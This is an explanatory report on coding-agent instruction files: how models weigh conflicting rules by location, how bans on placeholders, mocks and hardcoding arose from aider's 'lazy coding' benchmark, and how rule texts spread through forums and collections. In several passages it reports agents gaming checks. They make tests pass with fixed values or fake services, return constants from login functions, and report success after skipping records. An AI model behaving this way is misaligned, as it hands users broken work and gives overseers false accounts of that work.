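Build a quick prototype of the checkout page. Use a fake payment
service in the prototype, and tell me in your final message where it is.
```

This is explicit enough for the AGENTS.md rule to apply. The other toolmakers don't promise that it will override the files, but it at least makes clear what the developer wants.

VS Code's advice for the contradiction between the files is to remove or narrow the personal rule rather than add another rule to compensate. If the developer changed the personal rule to "never use mocks outside unit tests", the two files would no longer conflict about the tests in any tool, so load order and precedence wouldn't matter.

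### What models did in Harness-IF

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rule's location affects how models treat it. The team is mainly from ByteDance, whose model finished eleventh of twelve in the main experiment. A separate pilot they ran in April 2026 is most directly relevant to conflicts between instructions.

The pilot gave agents pairs of conflicting rules. The two rules in each pair were in different locations, chosen from the system prompt, a project file like CLAUDE.md, the user's message, the description of a tool, and the description of a skill (a reusable set of instructions for a particular kind of task). The team then swapped the two rules in fresh sessions to separate an agent's preference for a rule's content from its preference for a location. The team tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Simple automatic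 checks, which did not use another model, identified a clear winner in 889 of 916 runs.

The system prompt, project file and user's message tied for the strongest location, ahead of tool descriptions, with skill descriptions last. The team also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which converts wins and losses into a score for each location. If location A has score a and location B has score b, then:

```text
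chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b - a))
```

The project file scored 0.65, the user's message 0.60, the system prompt 0.57, tool descriptions -0.53 and skill descriptions -1.29. Under the formula, these scores mean a project file would beat the user's message about 51% of the time, a tool description about 76% of the time and a skill description about 87% of the time.

This result counts against the claim that explicit chat prompts override everything. Huang and colleagues point out that it also counts against a simple theory that later text wins, because the user's message comes last in the context window but only tied for first.

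The pilot is small, though. It used four invented conflicts about style, which may not predict how a model handles a fake payment service. Only six of the nine models reproduced the full ordering when the team analysed them individually. The pilot also treated the project file as a single location, so it can't show whether a personal file overrides a project file, the conflict Anthropic leaves open.

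The main experiment measured how often agents follow rules in ordinary work, without deliberately making the rules conflict. Huang and colleagues surveyed public instruction files and contributor guides, then added rules that language models had proposed and people had reviewed. They built 60 multi-turn coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. Twelve models attempted every task three times, which produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on 256 rules. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9% of the rules it could be scored on, GPT-5.5 83.1% and StepFun-3.5, in last place, 72.1%.

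| Location of the rule | Rules followed in the main experiment | Verdicts | Average rank in the conflict pilot (lower is stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 83.1% | 3,934 | 3.78 |
| Project file | 79.1% | 11,756 | 2.22 |
| Skill description | 78.6% | 11,072 | 4.56 |
| System prompt | 73.6% | 6,589 | 2.22 |
| User's message | 54.5% | 1,476 | 2.22 |

Huang and colleagues put each rule where a real author might plausibly have written it, so the locations contain different rules and the percentages don't rank the locations by strength. Every scored rule in the user's message went against what models tend to do unprompted, which probably explains much of the low figure for that location. Agents also follow a rule more easily when nothing contradicts it, so skill descriptions can score well here and still lose most direct conflicts. The figure for project files is still a useful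 rough guide. In a realistic mix of tasks, agents broke about one in five of the rules in those files.

An agent can comply with a rule by accident if it would have done the same thing anyway. To check for this, the team reran tasks on nine models without the rule and noted which rules went against the models' usual behaviour. They labelled other rules by judgement, and fewer than half of the verdicts in this category rest on the reruns. All twelve models followed these rules less often than the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, with compliance between 66.1% and 78.6%. An anti-placeholder rule makes a difference only when the agent would otherwise have left a placeholder, so this lower range is probably the better guide to how often agents would follow it.

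Prohibitions were no harder to follow than requirements. Agents broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade something or set a maximum, and 23.8% of those that required something or set a minimum. Since the two groups contain different rules, the comparison doesn't show whether rewording a particular ban would help.

The main experiment's percentages are uncertain because another model, GPT-5.2, helped decide 86.8% of the verdicts. When the team had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample, the two judges agreed on 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.163. The team also chose the 60 tasks from 80 candidates partly for how well they separated the models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the absolute figures because the same judge scored every model, but the team could not reliably separate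 any model from its neighbours in the ranking.

### Long sessions and summaries

Developers often complain that an agent forgets its instructions as a session goes on. In Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues compare models, locations and types of rule but not early and late turns, so the paper offers little evidence on this complaint. Anthropic does document that instructions can disappear when the `/compact` command replaces the conversation with a summary.

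Compaction can change which instructions are in conflict. In the checkout example, the project file's rule about unit tests comes back word for word after compaction. The developer's permission to use a fake payment service was only in the conversation, so if the summary leaves it out, the agent may later treat the fake service as a fault and replace it. Anthropic recommends moving any instruction that needs to last into CLAUDE.md.

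Suppose the top-level file bans mocks and `payments/CLAUDE.md` makes an exception for the payment service. After compaction, the subfolder's file doesn't reload straight away, so the model's context can contain the ban without the exception. An exception is safer in the same file as the rule it modifies.

Correcting a file mid-session may not help right away either. Copilot CLI doesn't apply the change until the developer exits and resumes the session or starts a new one, and Codex needs a restart. Claude Code should pick up a change to the top-level CLAUDE.md at the next compaction.

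## Where did the ban on placeholders, mocks and hardcoding come from?

The ban on placeholders is older than `.cursorrules`, the oldest of the common instruction file formats. By January 2024, about three months before Cursor introduced that format, developers were complaining that chat models left out parts of the code, and one toolmaker had built a benchmark to measure the problem. The bans on mocks came from work in which an agent runs the tests itself.

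### Missing code in chat replies

The early complaints centred on GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023 as a preview model named `gpt-4-1106-preview`. When a developer asked for a change to a long file, the model sometimes wrote the changed part and left a comment where the rest should have been:

```python
def checkout(cart):
    total = sum(item.price for item in cart)
    # ... rest of the code here ...
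```

Developers called it "lazy" coding when a model wrote a comment in place of existing code. This can be a sensible abbreviation in a chat window, because a person who pastes in the change by hand knows to keep the old lines. But if a program writes the reply straight into the file, it saves the comment and deletes the code that the comment refers to.

Aider is a program of this kind that runs in a terminal. The developer adds files to a chat, and aider applies the model's edits to them and commits the changes to Git. In its simplest mode, the model returns each changed file in full and aider overwrites the old version. The prompt for this mode forbids the model to shorten a file with "..." or with a comment such as "... rest of code...". This ban is partly a technical requirement, because one abbreviated reply could delete hundreds of working lines.

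### Aider's benchmark

*Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, by Aider's developer Paul Gauthier, describes a benchmark designed to provoke and measure lazy coding, and a new way of writing edits that reduced it. The article has no date, but Gauthier probably released the new format in December 2023 or January 2024. In a copy of Aider's repository from about 5 December, the release history had last changed on 17 November. The introduction in a later copy, last edited on 24 January, advertises the format as a remedy for "lazy" coding.

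His existing benchmark was of little use for this purpose because GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of its 133 short Python exercises, the ones with the most code. He needed tasks that required the model to reproduce a lot of existing code, so he wrote a script to search nine popular open-source Python projects for methods that would be tedious to move.

A method is a function that belongs to a class, a bundle of related code and data. The script looked for long methods inside classes at least twice their size. A long method had roughly 100 to 250 nodes or more in the syntax tree that Python builds when it parses code. The method also could not use `self`, the variable that ties it to its class, so that the model could move it out without rewriting it.

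The search produced 89 tasks. In each one, the model had to turn the method into a standalone function with the same name and update the calls to it. A correct answer is little more than cut and paste, which makes it easy to detect missing code. Gauthier's tests checked four things:

- The edited file is still valid Python.
- The method now exists as a function outside the class.
- The new function has about as many syntax-tree nodes as the old method.
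- The class is still there, and has shrunk by about the size of the method.

The third check catches lazy coding. If the model replaces a function's body with the comment "include original method body", the function has far too few nodes, because Python discards comments when it builds the syntax tree. Gauthier acknowledged that these checks do not prove that the model moved the code correctly.

The remedy was a change in how the model wrote its edits. Aider had been using SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, in which the model copies out the lines to find and then writes the lines to put in their place. Gauthier switched to a simplified version of the unified diff, the format in which Git displays changes. Minus signs mark the lines to remove and plus signs the lines to add:

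```diff
@@ ... @@
-def usd_to_eur(amount):
-    return amount * 0.90
+def usd_to_eur(amount):
+    rate = fetch_rate("USD", "EUR")
+    return amount * rate
```

Aider's prompt encouraged the model to replace whole functions instead of editing individual lines. When Gauthier removed that part of the prompt, editing errors rose by 30% to 50%.

| Model | Score with SEARCH/REPLACE | Score with unified diffs |
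|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-0613` (June 2023) | 26% | 59% |
| `gpt-4-1106-preview` (November 2023) | 20% | 61% |

GPT-4 Turbo left lazy comments in 12 of the 89 tasks with the old format and in four with unified diffs, which is where the "3X" in the title comes from. But the pass rate rose from 20% to 61%, or about 36 more tasks, while lazy comments disappeared from only eight. Even if all eight went from failing to passing, they would account for less than a quarter of the improvement. Much of the rest may have come from edits that aider could now apply without errors. The benchmark measures how well a model completes a long edit, and laziness is one of several ways to fail.

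The older model's scores need similar caution because its context window held only about 8,000 tokens. That was too small for 28% of the files, so the model could not have scored above 72%. Its overall score of 59% amounts to about four in five of the files that did fit.

The rate of 12 in 89 doesn't measure how often GPT-4 Turbo was lazy in everyday use, because Gauthier chose the tasks to bring out the behaviour. The two or three cases among 133 short exercises may be closer to the rate for small jobs. Developers with large files would have seen it more often.

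Gauthier attributed the improvement to diffs looking like data for a program to read. A model writing for a person may leave informal notes about what to fill in, but a program that applies diffs needs every line. The results fit this explanation, although his benchmark did not test it separately from the format.

He had also tried prompts about being "tireless and diligent", but unified diffs beat them and his other alternatives by a wide margin. Many developers had been telling models that the user was blind, had no hands, would pay a $2,000 tip or had a trauma about truncated code, but these appeals lowered the scores with both editing formats.

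### New models, old complaint

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in January 2024, when it released `gpt-4-0125-preview` and said the update was meant to reduce cases of "laziness", in which the model doesn't finish a task. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports Gauthier's benchmark results for the new model. With unified diffs, the January model scored worse than the November one. With SEARCH/REPLACE it scored better, though still below what either model achieved with diffs. So OpenAI may have partly fixed the problem for some code formats, while aider's users, who by then had diffs as the default, got worse results.

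A bigger drop came in April. Aider (2024) reported that `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` seemed "much more prone" to lazy coding than the preview models. According to Aider's release notes, it scored 34.1% on the refactoring benchmark. It scored 61.7% on the short exercises, about the same as the June 2023 GPT-4. One would expect that gap if the model's main weakness was reproducing a lot of code.

Cursor announced this same model alongside `.cursorrules`, so developers got a file for standing instructions within days of getting a model that was unusually likely to leave code out. There is no evidence that Cursor created the format for that reason, but many of the first people to write such a file would have had a recent reason to ban placeholders in it.

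Other models did better within weeks. Aider listed GPT-4o at 62.9% on the refactoring benchmark and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 72.3%. In July 2024, Aider began to let Claude 3.5 Sonnet write replies longer than 4,000 tokens, describing it as the first model able to write such large, coherent edits. This change addressed a separate cause of missing code, since a reply that hits a length limit stops mid-function even if the model was instructed to be diligent.

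Sonnet also drew the opposite complaint. Shortly before the July change, Gauthier had revised aider's prompts to discourage Sonnet from wasting tokens on code that didn't need to change. Aider now has two optional prompt reminders, named `lazy` and `overeager`. The `overeager` reminder tells the model to do only what the user asks and to leave unrelated code alone. A developer who copied only the `lazy` reminder might be correcting a fault their model doesn't have.

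### "Diligent and tireless"

The `lazy` reminder begins "You are diligent and tireless!" Its other two sentences forbid the model to leave comments that describe code "without implementing it" and require it to "COMPLETELY IMPLEMENT the needed code".

All three also appear in a thread on Cursor's forum, *Share your "Rules for AI"*. The member who opened the thread, a cybersecurity professional, put them under the heading "Final Notes" at the end of his instructions. He replaced the exclamation mark after "tireless" with a full stop and left the rest unchanged, including the capitals on "NEVER" and "COMPLETELY IMPLEMENT".

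The forum post's text is undated, but it was probably written in October or November 2024. Its author asked for Python 3.12.7 or later and described 2.9 as the latest release of Pydantic, a popular Python library. Python 3.12.7 came out in October 2024, and Pydantic 2.10 followed in November. Gauthier had reported testing prompts with the same pair of adjectives some nine months or more earlier.

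The forum member admitted that he "stole a bunch of this from somewhere else", and that it came from several places he could no longer name. Aider is very likely one of them, directly or through someone else's file. His text and Aider's share the same three sentences in the same order, with the same words in capitals, and two people would be unlikely to write that independently. Gauthier's article does not include the full reminder, so he and the forum member may both have taken it from an earlier text.

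A Cursor user could easily have come across aider's prompts by then. In July 2024 Willison (2024), a software developer, told readers of his blog which files they were in and called them "pretty fascinating". The developers of gpt-engineer, another AI coding tool, had also borrowed from Gauthier. They thanked him for inspiration in their acknowledgements and described their prompt for improving existing code as strongly based on his. However, they cited the aider file for an older editing format, so this is evidence that people reused aider's prompts in general, not that they passed on the three sentences.

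### Wordings that anyone could have written

Most anti-placeholder rules have no such fingerprint. The same forum thread contains several:

| Wording in the thread | Probable date | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| "strictly forbidden from inserting or adding placeholders" | Late 2024 or later | Gaps, especially in code meant to replace existing code |
| "real API calls, no mocks" | Late 2024 or later | Stand-ins for outside services in integration tests |
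| "Do not leave any to-do items, placeholders, or incomplete parts" | January 2025 or later | Unfinished work of any kind |

The dates come from the order of the posts. All three follow the opening post, from autumn 2024. The last also follows a post whose author had used DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025.

The forum member's wording closely resembles a line from Cursor templates, "leave NO todo's, placeholders or missing pieces". Both list the same three things in the same order, so the forum member may have reworded the template or had a model do it. Copying seems somewhat more likely than coincidence, but the three items are an obvious list for anyone who wants finished code, and the case for copying is far weaker than it is for aider's three sentences. The resemblance also can't establish when the template line first appeared, because a paraphrase from 2025 or later could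 be based on an original from 2023.

The rule against "inserting or adding placeholders" could easily have been written independently of aider's prompts. Its author singled out code meant to edit or replace existing code, where an abbreviated reply does the most damage. Anyone who had lost working code to a "rest of code here" comment might have written the same rule.

Users of other models had the same experience. On Google's developer forum, a user named USEnglish complained in *The problem with the laziness of the model* that Gemini skipped the last details of a change and left comments in their place until told to write out the code in full. The reply recommended asking in the first prompt for complete code and telling the model not to cut its answer short. The post is undated and doesn't mention aider or Cursor. Because the complaint leads so directly to the instruction, any rule that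 simply asks for complete code is at least as likely to have been invented independently as copied.

Some rules in the thread weren't based on faults their authors had seen. The member who used R1 gave it the whole discussion and asked for a perfect set of rules. R1 produced a "Quantum-Enhanced" framework with an "Anti-Hallucination Shield" and a requirement to optimise code across 137 dimensions. It contained no ban on placeholders, although people in the thread had repeatedly asked for one. The member who posted it seems to have found it funny, but another asked whether there was a final recommendation. A newcomer to such a thread could struggle to tell which rules came from experience.

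### Agents that run the tests

When a chat model left out half a function, a person usually had to find the gap. A coding agent can run the tests and keep editing until they pass, so the shortcuts that remain are the ones the tests don't catch.

In the currency converter described earlier, the fixed rate passes the test. If the agent leaves only `# TODO: fetch the live rate` in the function, the test fails and the agent has to try again. Aider's reminder forbids the TODO comment and requires the agent to implement the needed code, but an agent could treat the fixed rate as an implementation. A developer who finds a fixed rate in the finished product needs a rule about made-up values or about what the tests may replace.

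Some members of *Share your "Rules for AI"* were already working this way. One had written a `/do-issue` command that told the agent to start a new branch, make the requested changes, test them fully, commit them and prepare them for review. The agent had to ask for confirmation before committing, unless the developer had already waived that step. The member said the command was fun with YOLO mode, a Cursor setting that let the agent run commands without asking each time.

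The ban on mocks comes from a much longer set of rules by another member. It requires integration tests, which check whether several parts of a system work together, to call the real outside services. If a test fails, the agent must look at the error, the environment and the login details before considering changing the test. It must also run the full set of tests before finishing.

These rules are meant to stop an agent from making a failing test pass by replacing a real service with a fake one or by editing the test. The author doesn't describe an incident of this kind, but the rest of the file suggests that he was writing from experience. It tells the agent many times to stop asking questions once the user has said "proceed", which few people would do unless an agent had frustrated them.

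The opening post in the same thread, by contrast, includes the instruction to "mock fetch requests and responses where applicable", a few lines above its demand for complete code. Its author evidently saw no contradiction, since a fake response in a test leaves the product's code complete. The ban on mocks was therefore a separate rule that addressed a different fault, though developers now often put it in the same sentence as the ban on placeholders.

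### A payment function that took no payments

*5 Cursor AI Rules That Save Hours Every Week (Real Examples)* gives the code that its author blamed for a rule. The author builds subscription software with Cursor and complained that, without the rule, the agent constantly produced functions like this one:

```javascript
async function processPayment(amount) {
  // TODO: Implement payment processing
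  console.log('Payment amount:', amount);
}
```

The function prints the amount but doesn't charge the customer. It finishes without an error, so an online shop could carry on as if the customer had paid. The author's rule forbids comments such as "// TODO" and "// implement later" and requires the agent to either write the code at once or say what information it needs. The second option matters here because the agent may not know which payment company the shop uses.

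The article advertises a version of its rules for Claude Code, so it dates from February 2025 at the earliest, more than a year after aider's benchmark. By then the ban on TODO comments was familiar, and the author could have adapted it from another file. The article's account of the fault is more useful than its claims about the remedy, because the author was selling a pack of 50 rules and gave no measurements to show that this one saves about two hours a week. The article describes a type of mistake that the author says kept happening, but it doesn't describe a particular release in which customers got something for free.

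Even the article's corrected example may be incomplete. It stops with an error if the secret key for Stripe, a payment company, is missing, which is clearly better than silently reporting success. It then creates a Stripe payment intent and returns the result. This sets up a payment, but another step has to confirm it with the customer's card. Unless the shop does this elsewhere, the code takes no money, even though it contains no TODO comment.

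The same article also bans hardcoding, but for a different purpose. Its rule covers values that belong in environment variables, the settings that a program reads from the system it runs on. The example is a Stripe key written directly into the code, where anyone with access to the project could copy it. Programmers had this rule long before coding agents existed, because it protects secrets and lets one program run with different settings. A fixed exchange rate written to satisfy a test causes a different problem, because it makes the program's answers wrong. If a developer copies the words "never hardcode values" from a list of security rules, the ban also covers the fake rate, even if whoever wrote the rule was thinking only of passwords and keys.

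## How do rule texts pass from one project to another?

The simplest way to get an anti-placeholder rule is to copy one from someone else's file. Collections, packages and commands built into some coding agents now make this even easier. These routes differ in how much of a rule's history they preserve, such as who wrote it, which model it was written for and what mistake prompted it.

### Forum threads and personal files

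The user who started the thread *Share your "Rules for AI"* posted his rules in autumn 2024. Another user asked where to put them, and the answer was to save them as `.cursorrules` at the root of the repository or paste them into Cursor's settings. Either way, the copy is plain text with no link back to the thread.

Some forum members revise a shared rule text and post their version in the same thread. In *How to make Auto mode in Cursor useful*, an undated thread, a member posted instructions and asked others to share improvements. One reply offered an "upgrade" under which the agent must implement every request completely and never suggest manual steps. This goes further than a ban on placeholders and may do harm, because an honest agent has to suggest a manual step when only the user can create an account that a feature needs.

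Developers also publish whole files as gists, which GitHub provides for sharing a file or two without a full repository. The accounts cheiff and karlhorky each have a gist titled *Rock solid*, containing a policy for Cursor with the same opening. Very likely one owner copied the other or both copied a third person, but the matching text doesn't show who wrote the policy.

Developers also reuse their own rules. As of the version published on 4 February 2026, the `rules` package of the command-line tool kool stores a developer's Cursor rule files in one personal folder and copies the chosen ones into each new project. A developer can therefore keep using a rule for years after the one bad experience that prompted it.

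### How a rule collection works

PatrickJS (2024) created *Awesome CursorRules*, which became one of the best-known collections of rules, on 16 September 2024. Anyone with a GitHub account can copy the repository, add a folder containing a `.cursorrules` file, list the file in the main README and submit the change as a pull request, which a maintainer can accept or refuse. Contributions must be original or properly credited, and follow guidelines on formatting, naming and good practice. Contributors don't have to show that a rule changes what an agent does.

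A user copies the chosen file into a project by hand or downloads it with a VS Code extension. Contributors may put credit in a separate README, but PatrickJS tells users to copy only the `.cursorrules` file, so the credit usually isn't copied. The collection's CC0 licence waives copyright as far as the law allows, so users don't have to credit anyone. Later corrections to the original file don't update the copies.

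The collection may itself have begun as a bulk copy. It listed about 130 files, although the repository was last changed only three days after it was created. Many of the longer folder names stop at exactly 50 characters, some in the middle of a word, as in `deno-integration-techniques-cursorrules-prompt-fil`. Most likely somebody gathered the files from elsewhere with a script, in which case many of the texts would have appeared in one or two other places first.

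cursor.directory, a website with its own repository, started with a similar process. pontusab, in *cursor.directory*, asked contributors to fork the code and add their rule to a data file. A later guide, *How to Contribute to Directories*, covers rules for both Cursor and Windsurf, another AI code editor, and asks that prompts be "accurate, clear, actionable, and tested". A contributor could meet the last condition by trying a prompt once.

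These sites also link to one another or list one another's rules. PatrickJS links to cursor.directory, and mdskills, a separate registry, lists 189 rules from his collection on its *PatrickJS* page. In 2026 the Cooperative Computing Lab, a university research group, recommended cursor.directory for community templates in its post *Cursor Rules in Research Computing*. The post also advises readers to refine their rules when they see a mistake twice, which developers can do with copied rules as well as new ones.

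Old rule text can remain available after its file format goes out of date. For example, PatrickJS's folder *html-tailwind-css-javascript-cursorrules-prompt-fi* contains a 1.2-kilobyte `.cursorrules` file beside two newer `.mdc` files of 1.1 kilobytes and 487 bytes. The sizes are consistent with someone splitting the old file in two and adding metadata.

People soon began collecting rule files in the new format. By 3 March 2025, little more than a month after Cursor announced project rules, sanjeed5 had published a collection of 879 files and a command-line tool to search and download them (*Created a collection of 879 .mdc Cursor Rules files for you all*, 2025). One person probably could not have tried all of them in that time.

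### What the popularity figures measure

| Collection | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-cursorrules | 660 stars, 40 forks | 12 October 2024 |
| awesome-cursorrules | 31,776 stars | About July 2025 |
| awesome-cursorrules | About 40,000 stars, 219 entries | Mid-2026 |
| cursor.directory's repository | 3,540 stars, 473 forks | Undated |
| cursor.directory's website | "92.1k+ developers" | Undated |

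The middle figures for awesome-cursorrules come from SourcePulse's *awesome-cursorrules* and Context Awesome's *awesome-cursorrules*. SourcePulse reported 7,876 new stars in the 90 days before its count. The collection then took roughly a year to gain about that many more. By then Cursor had moved on to project rules, which may partly explain the slowdown.

A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add. It doesn't show that the user copied a rule, and people can copy rules without leaving a star. Download counts are a better measure of use, but few are available. mdskills appears to show 47 downloads for its most popular listed rule, "Clean Code", and 18 for a set of FastAPI rules. Most people who want these files probably take them straight from GitHub, so low download counts don't mean the rules go unused.

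Cursor Directory now presents its rules as plugins. The one for Next.js, a web framework, is listed with an unlabeled figure of 40.3k, which could be a count of installations, page views or something else.

The attention a collection gets also isn't a measure of its quality. *cursorrules* (Qwertic, 2024), a collection with the same purpose as PatrickJS's, opened six days earlier and had 24 stars in June 2025. PatrickJS's collection reached second place on GitHub's list of trending repositories on 22 January 2025, according to Star History. Being on that list brings more visitors, some of whom add stars.

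### Packages, plugins and bundled templates

A package can install dozens of rules with one command. pekral, in *Cursor Rules for PHP and Laravel*, distributes rules through Composer, the tool that PHP developers already use to install code libraries:

```bash
composer require pekral/cursor-rules --dev
vendor/bin/cursor-rules install --editor=claude
```

The second command copies the rule files into `.claude/rules` and adds a CLAUDE.md if the project has none. Other options install the rules for Cursor, for Codex, or for Claude Code, Cursor and Codex together. The Codex option puts the files in `.codex/rules`, but pekral warns that nobody has confirmed that Codex loads rules from there.

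Unlike pasted text, packages have version numbers, and the package had reached version 0.9.1 by November 2026. But the installer doesn't replace existing files unless the developer adds `--force`, so a project can upgrade to the newest package and still use outdated rules. Installing with `--symlink` avoids this on systems that allow links, because the project then points to the package's own files. The installer never overwrites an existing CLAUDE.md, even with `--force`, so the team keeps its own instructions, including any that are outdated.

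Developers can also let Composer install the rules automatically whenever it installs or updates the project's packages. pekral leaves this off by default, but if one developer switches it on, colleagues can receive the rules without reading any of them.

Toolmakers also publish templates. By mid-2025, the software company JetBrains had added a section for Django, a Python web framework, to the guidelines for its coding agent Junie, according to the Django forum thread *AI Agent Rules*. A forum member described the section as broad enough for all new Django projects and much less opinionated than his own rules.

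Developers sometimes give credit when they borrow from another toolkit. pekral labels one of the package's skills as adapted from a skill in ECC, another toolkit. gpt-engineer's developers credited Gauthier's prompt in *We thank the following people for inspiration*. In both cases, the developers kept a list of the parts they used, which few would do for a pasted paragraph.

### How old text enters a new file

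Claude Code's `/init` command examines a project's code for build commands, tests and conventions, then writes a first CLAUDE.md. Anthropic says that if the repository already has an AGENTS.md, `/init` also incorporates "the relevant parts" of it. The command also reads other tools' files, including Cursor's `.cursorrules`, Windsurf's `.windsurfrules` and the rules folder of the coding agent Devin.

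Suppose a team pasted "never leave placeholder comments" into `.cursorrules` in April 2024 because GPT-4 Turbo kept deleting the team's code. Two years later, the team switches to Claude Code and a developer runs `/init`. This may copy the rule into the new CLAUDE.md, although nobody has considered whether the new model also deletes code. The rule then looks new, and its entry in the project's history is dated 2026.

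Whether the ban carries over depends on what the model selects as relevant. The model may also reword the ban, which would make the copy hard to find with an exact-text search. If a CLAUDE.md already exists, `/init` suggests improvements instead of replacing it. An optional interactive version shows its proposal before writing any files, so the developer can drop old rules.

Imports and symbolic links carry text across tools without rewording it. One member of *AI Agent Rules*, whose colleagues each chose their own editor, planned a script to copy a single `agents.md` into the files for Claude, Copilot and Junie. Another member suggested symbolic links, which Git can store. With links, the tools all read one file, so any change, whether a correction or a bad rule, reaches every tool at once.

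Some programs convert rules from Cursor's newer `.mdc` format for use with other tools. Rule-porter, which had its own thread on Cursor's forum by February 2026, turns them into CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or Copilot instructions. Conversion can make a rule apply more widely. AGENTS.md has no path patterns, for example, so a ban on mocks that Cursor applied only to the payments folder would need new wording to stay limited to that folder.

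### Following one sentence

Aider's `lazy` reminder includes the sentence "You NEVER leave comments describing code without implementing it!" The table shows two later copies of this sentence, followed by a similar rule that may be unrelated.

| Text | Probable date | Kept | Changed | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider's `lazy` reminder | Full text undated; Aider tested related wording by about January 2024 | | | Earliest known relative |
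| Web development rules in *Share your "Rules for AI"* | October or November 2024 | The whole sentence, with its capitals | An optional reminder became a permanent rule | Inferred, but very likely |
| Python rules in the same post | October or November 2024 | The whole sentence | A different kind of project | Stated by the member |
| First rule in *5 Cursor AI Rules That Save Hours Every Week (Real Examples)* | February 2025 or later | The ban on comments in place of code | Names "// TODO"; lets the agent ask for missing information | Shared subject only |

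The wording barely changed between aider and the forum. Aider's reminder is optional, but the forum member said he included his "Final Notes" section "in basically everything". He mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Aider had to use its prompts to restrain Sonnet, so the sentence may have encouraged the behavior those prompts were meant to limit.

His other rules show how a line can stay in a rule set after it stops being useful. The same two rule sets include a line telling the model not to remind users that it is a language model. The member couldn't recall the last time a model had done so, but he kept the line as a "buffer" because his security work involved suspicious-looking code. The line used only a few tokens, and he had no easy way to learn whether removing it would matter.

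Another line in the thread shows sharpening better than the ban does. The member who opened the thread told the model that leading AI scientists had "expertly engineered" it to write code while working alongside humans. A later member used nearly the same sentence, but left out the humans and gave the model the "sole purpose" of producing "flawless" programs that are "completely error-free". He probably took the line from the opening post, though both could have found it elsewhere. The stronger version sets a higher standard but gives the model no new information about how to meet it.

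### The guidelines attributed to Andrej Karpathy

A far more popular file spread with the name of Andrej Karpathy attached. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI and Tesla. On 26 January 2026 he posted complaints about how models write code. The developer Forrest Chang turned them into a 65-line CLAUDE.md file and published it as `forrestchang/andrej-karpathy-skills`.

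Karpathy did not write the file. On 30 October, Agentpedia (2026) checked the repository and Karpathy's post and described the project as a community project, not an official release from Karpathy or Anthropic. Flowhat's *What Is Andrej Karpathy Skills?* (2026) had reached the same conclusion about Karpathy in May. By October the repository had moved to an organisation called multica-ai, so its address no longer included Chang's name but still included Karpathy's.

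The file has four principles: think before coding, keep things simple, change only what the task requires, and work towards goals that the agent can check. None of them forbids placeholders. The advice on goals comes closest because it asks for tests, but tests can miss hardcoded values, as when the converter with the fixed exchange rate passed its test.

A developer called Mnimiy filled this gap in May 2026 with eight more rules. Agentpedia's *Karpathy CLAUDE.md Rules + 8 More* describes the incident behind each one. In one case, 12 tests for a login function all passed while logins failed in the live product, because the function returned a constant. The resulting rule requires tests to check behaviour. Another rule, written after a data migration silently skipped 14% of the records, forbids the agent to report success when it has bypassed something. Together, these two rules serve much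 of the purpose of an anti-placeholder rule, though neither uses the word "placeholder".

The 12-rule template still credits its sources, though unevenly. Its headings read "Karpathy via Forrest Chang" and "Mnimiy, May 2026", and elsewhere Agentpedia calls Chang's text "the original Karpathy template". The content changed more than the credit. For work with several steps, forrestchang's *andrej-karpathy-skills* tells the agent to state a brief plan with a check for each step. Under the "Karpathy via Forrest Chang" heading, the 12-rule template says "Do not narrate steps", which is close to the opposite. The heading therefore credits Karpathy with an instruction that neither he nor Chang gave.

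Versions are also hard to follow. Repo Appraisals' *forrestchang/andrej-karpathy-skills* found no numbered releases in the repository, so a developer can't tell from a pasted copy how old it is. The README states an MIT licence, which requires copies to keep the licence notice. But the repository had no licence file to copy on 10 September 2026, when a listing of forrestchang's *karpathy-guidelines* recorded the repository's details.

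The same listing showed 211,974 stars, about five times as many as awesome-cursorrules had. In an earlier article, when the count was 120,000, Agentpedia claimed that most of the developers who had starred the repository were still using the four rules, but star counts can't show how many developers use them.

### Why developers copy rules

Rule texts spread partly because pasting a paragraph takes seconds and deleting it later is just as easy. But this is equally true of every rule in a collection of 200, so it can't explain why bans on placeholders spread and most other rules didn't.

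Shared frustration explains the choice better. Someone who has just lost working code will immediately see the point of a rule against placeholders, though they might just as easily write their own.

Some texts spread partly because they carry a well-known author's name. Chang's repository, which had Karpathy's name in its title, gained 5,828 stars on its first day, according to Agentpedia. The same 65 lines probably wouldn't have done so well under a generic title, although nobody has tested this. Authority doesn't explain the spread of the aider sentence, because the forum member who shared it couldn't remember where he got it and named no author.

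Copied rules probably persist mainly because developers lack feedback on whether they work. In *The peril of laziness lost*, a discussion among programmers, one developer said that the most prominent entry in their CLAUDE.md was a quotation saying that perfection is reached when nothing is left to take away. Another asked whether they had run the same task with and without the quotation, ten times each, and complained about people who share such tricks with "zero idea if they work".

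This test takes little work by research standards, but a lot for someone who wants to finish a feature. Without it, people can mistake a good session for proof that the rule works, or respond to a bad one by putting the rule in capitals. Aider tested widely circulated pleas about blind users and $2,000 tips, and found that they lowered scores on its benchmark. So a text can spread without working, at least when most people who pass it on never measure its effect.

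Some authors report measurements. Mnimiy claims that mistakes occurred in about 41% of tasks with no instruction file, 11% with Chang's four rules and 3% with all twelve. But Mnimiy ran the study, and Agentpedia doesn't explain how 50 tasks produced these percentages. Three per cent of 50 is 1.5 tasks, so the figures must involve repeated runs, rounding or another method of counting. Tessl's *andrej-karpathy-skills* page reports a success rate 1.14 times the baseline with Chang's guidelines, based on only three scenarios. Neither result gives developers much reason to expect the same in their own projects.

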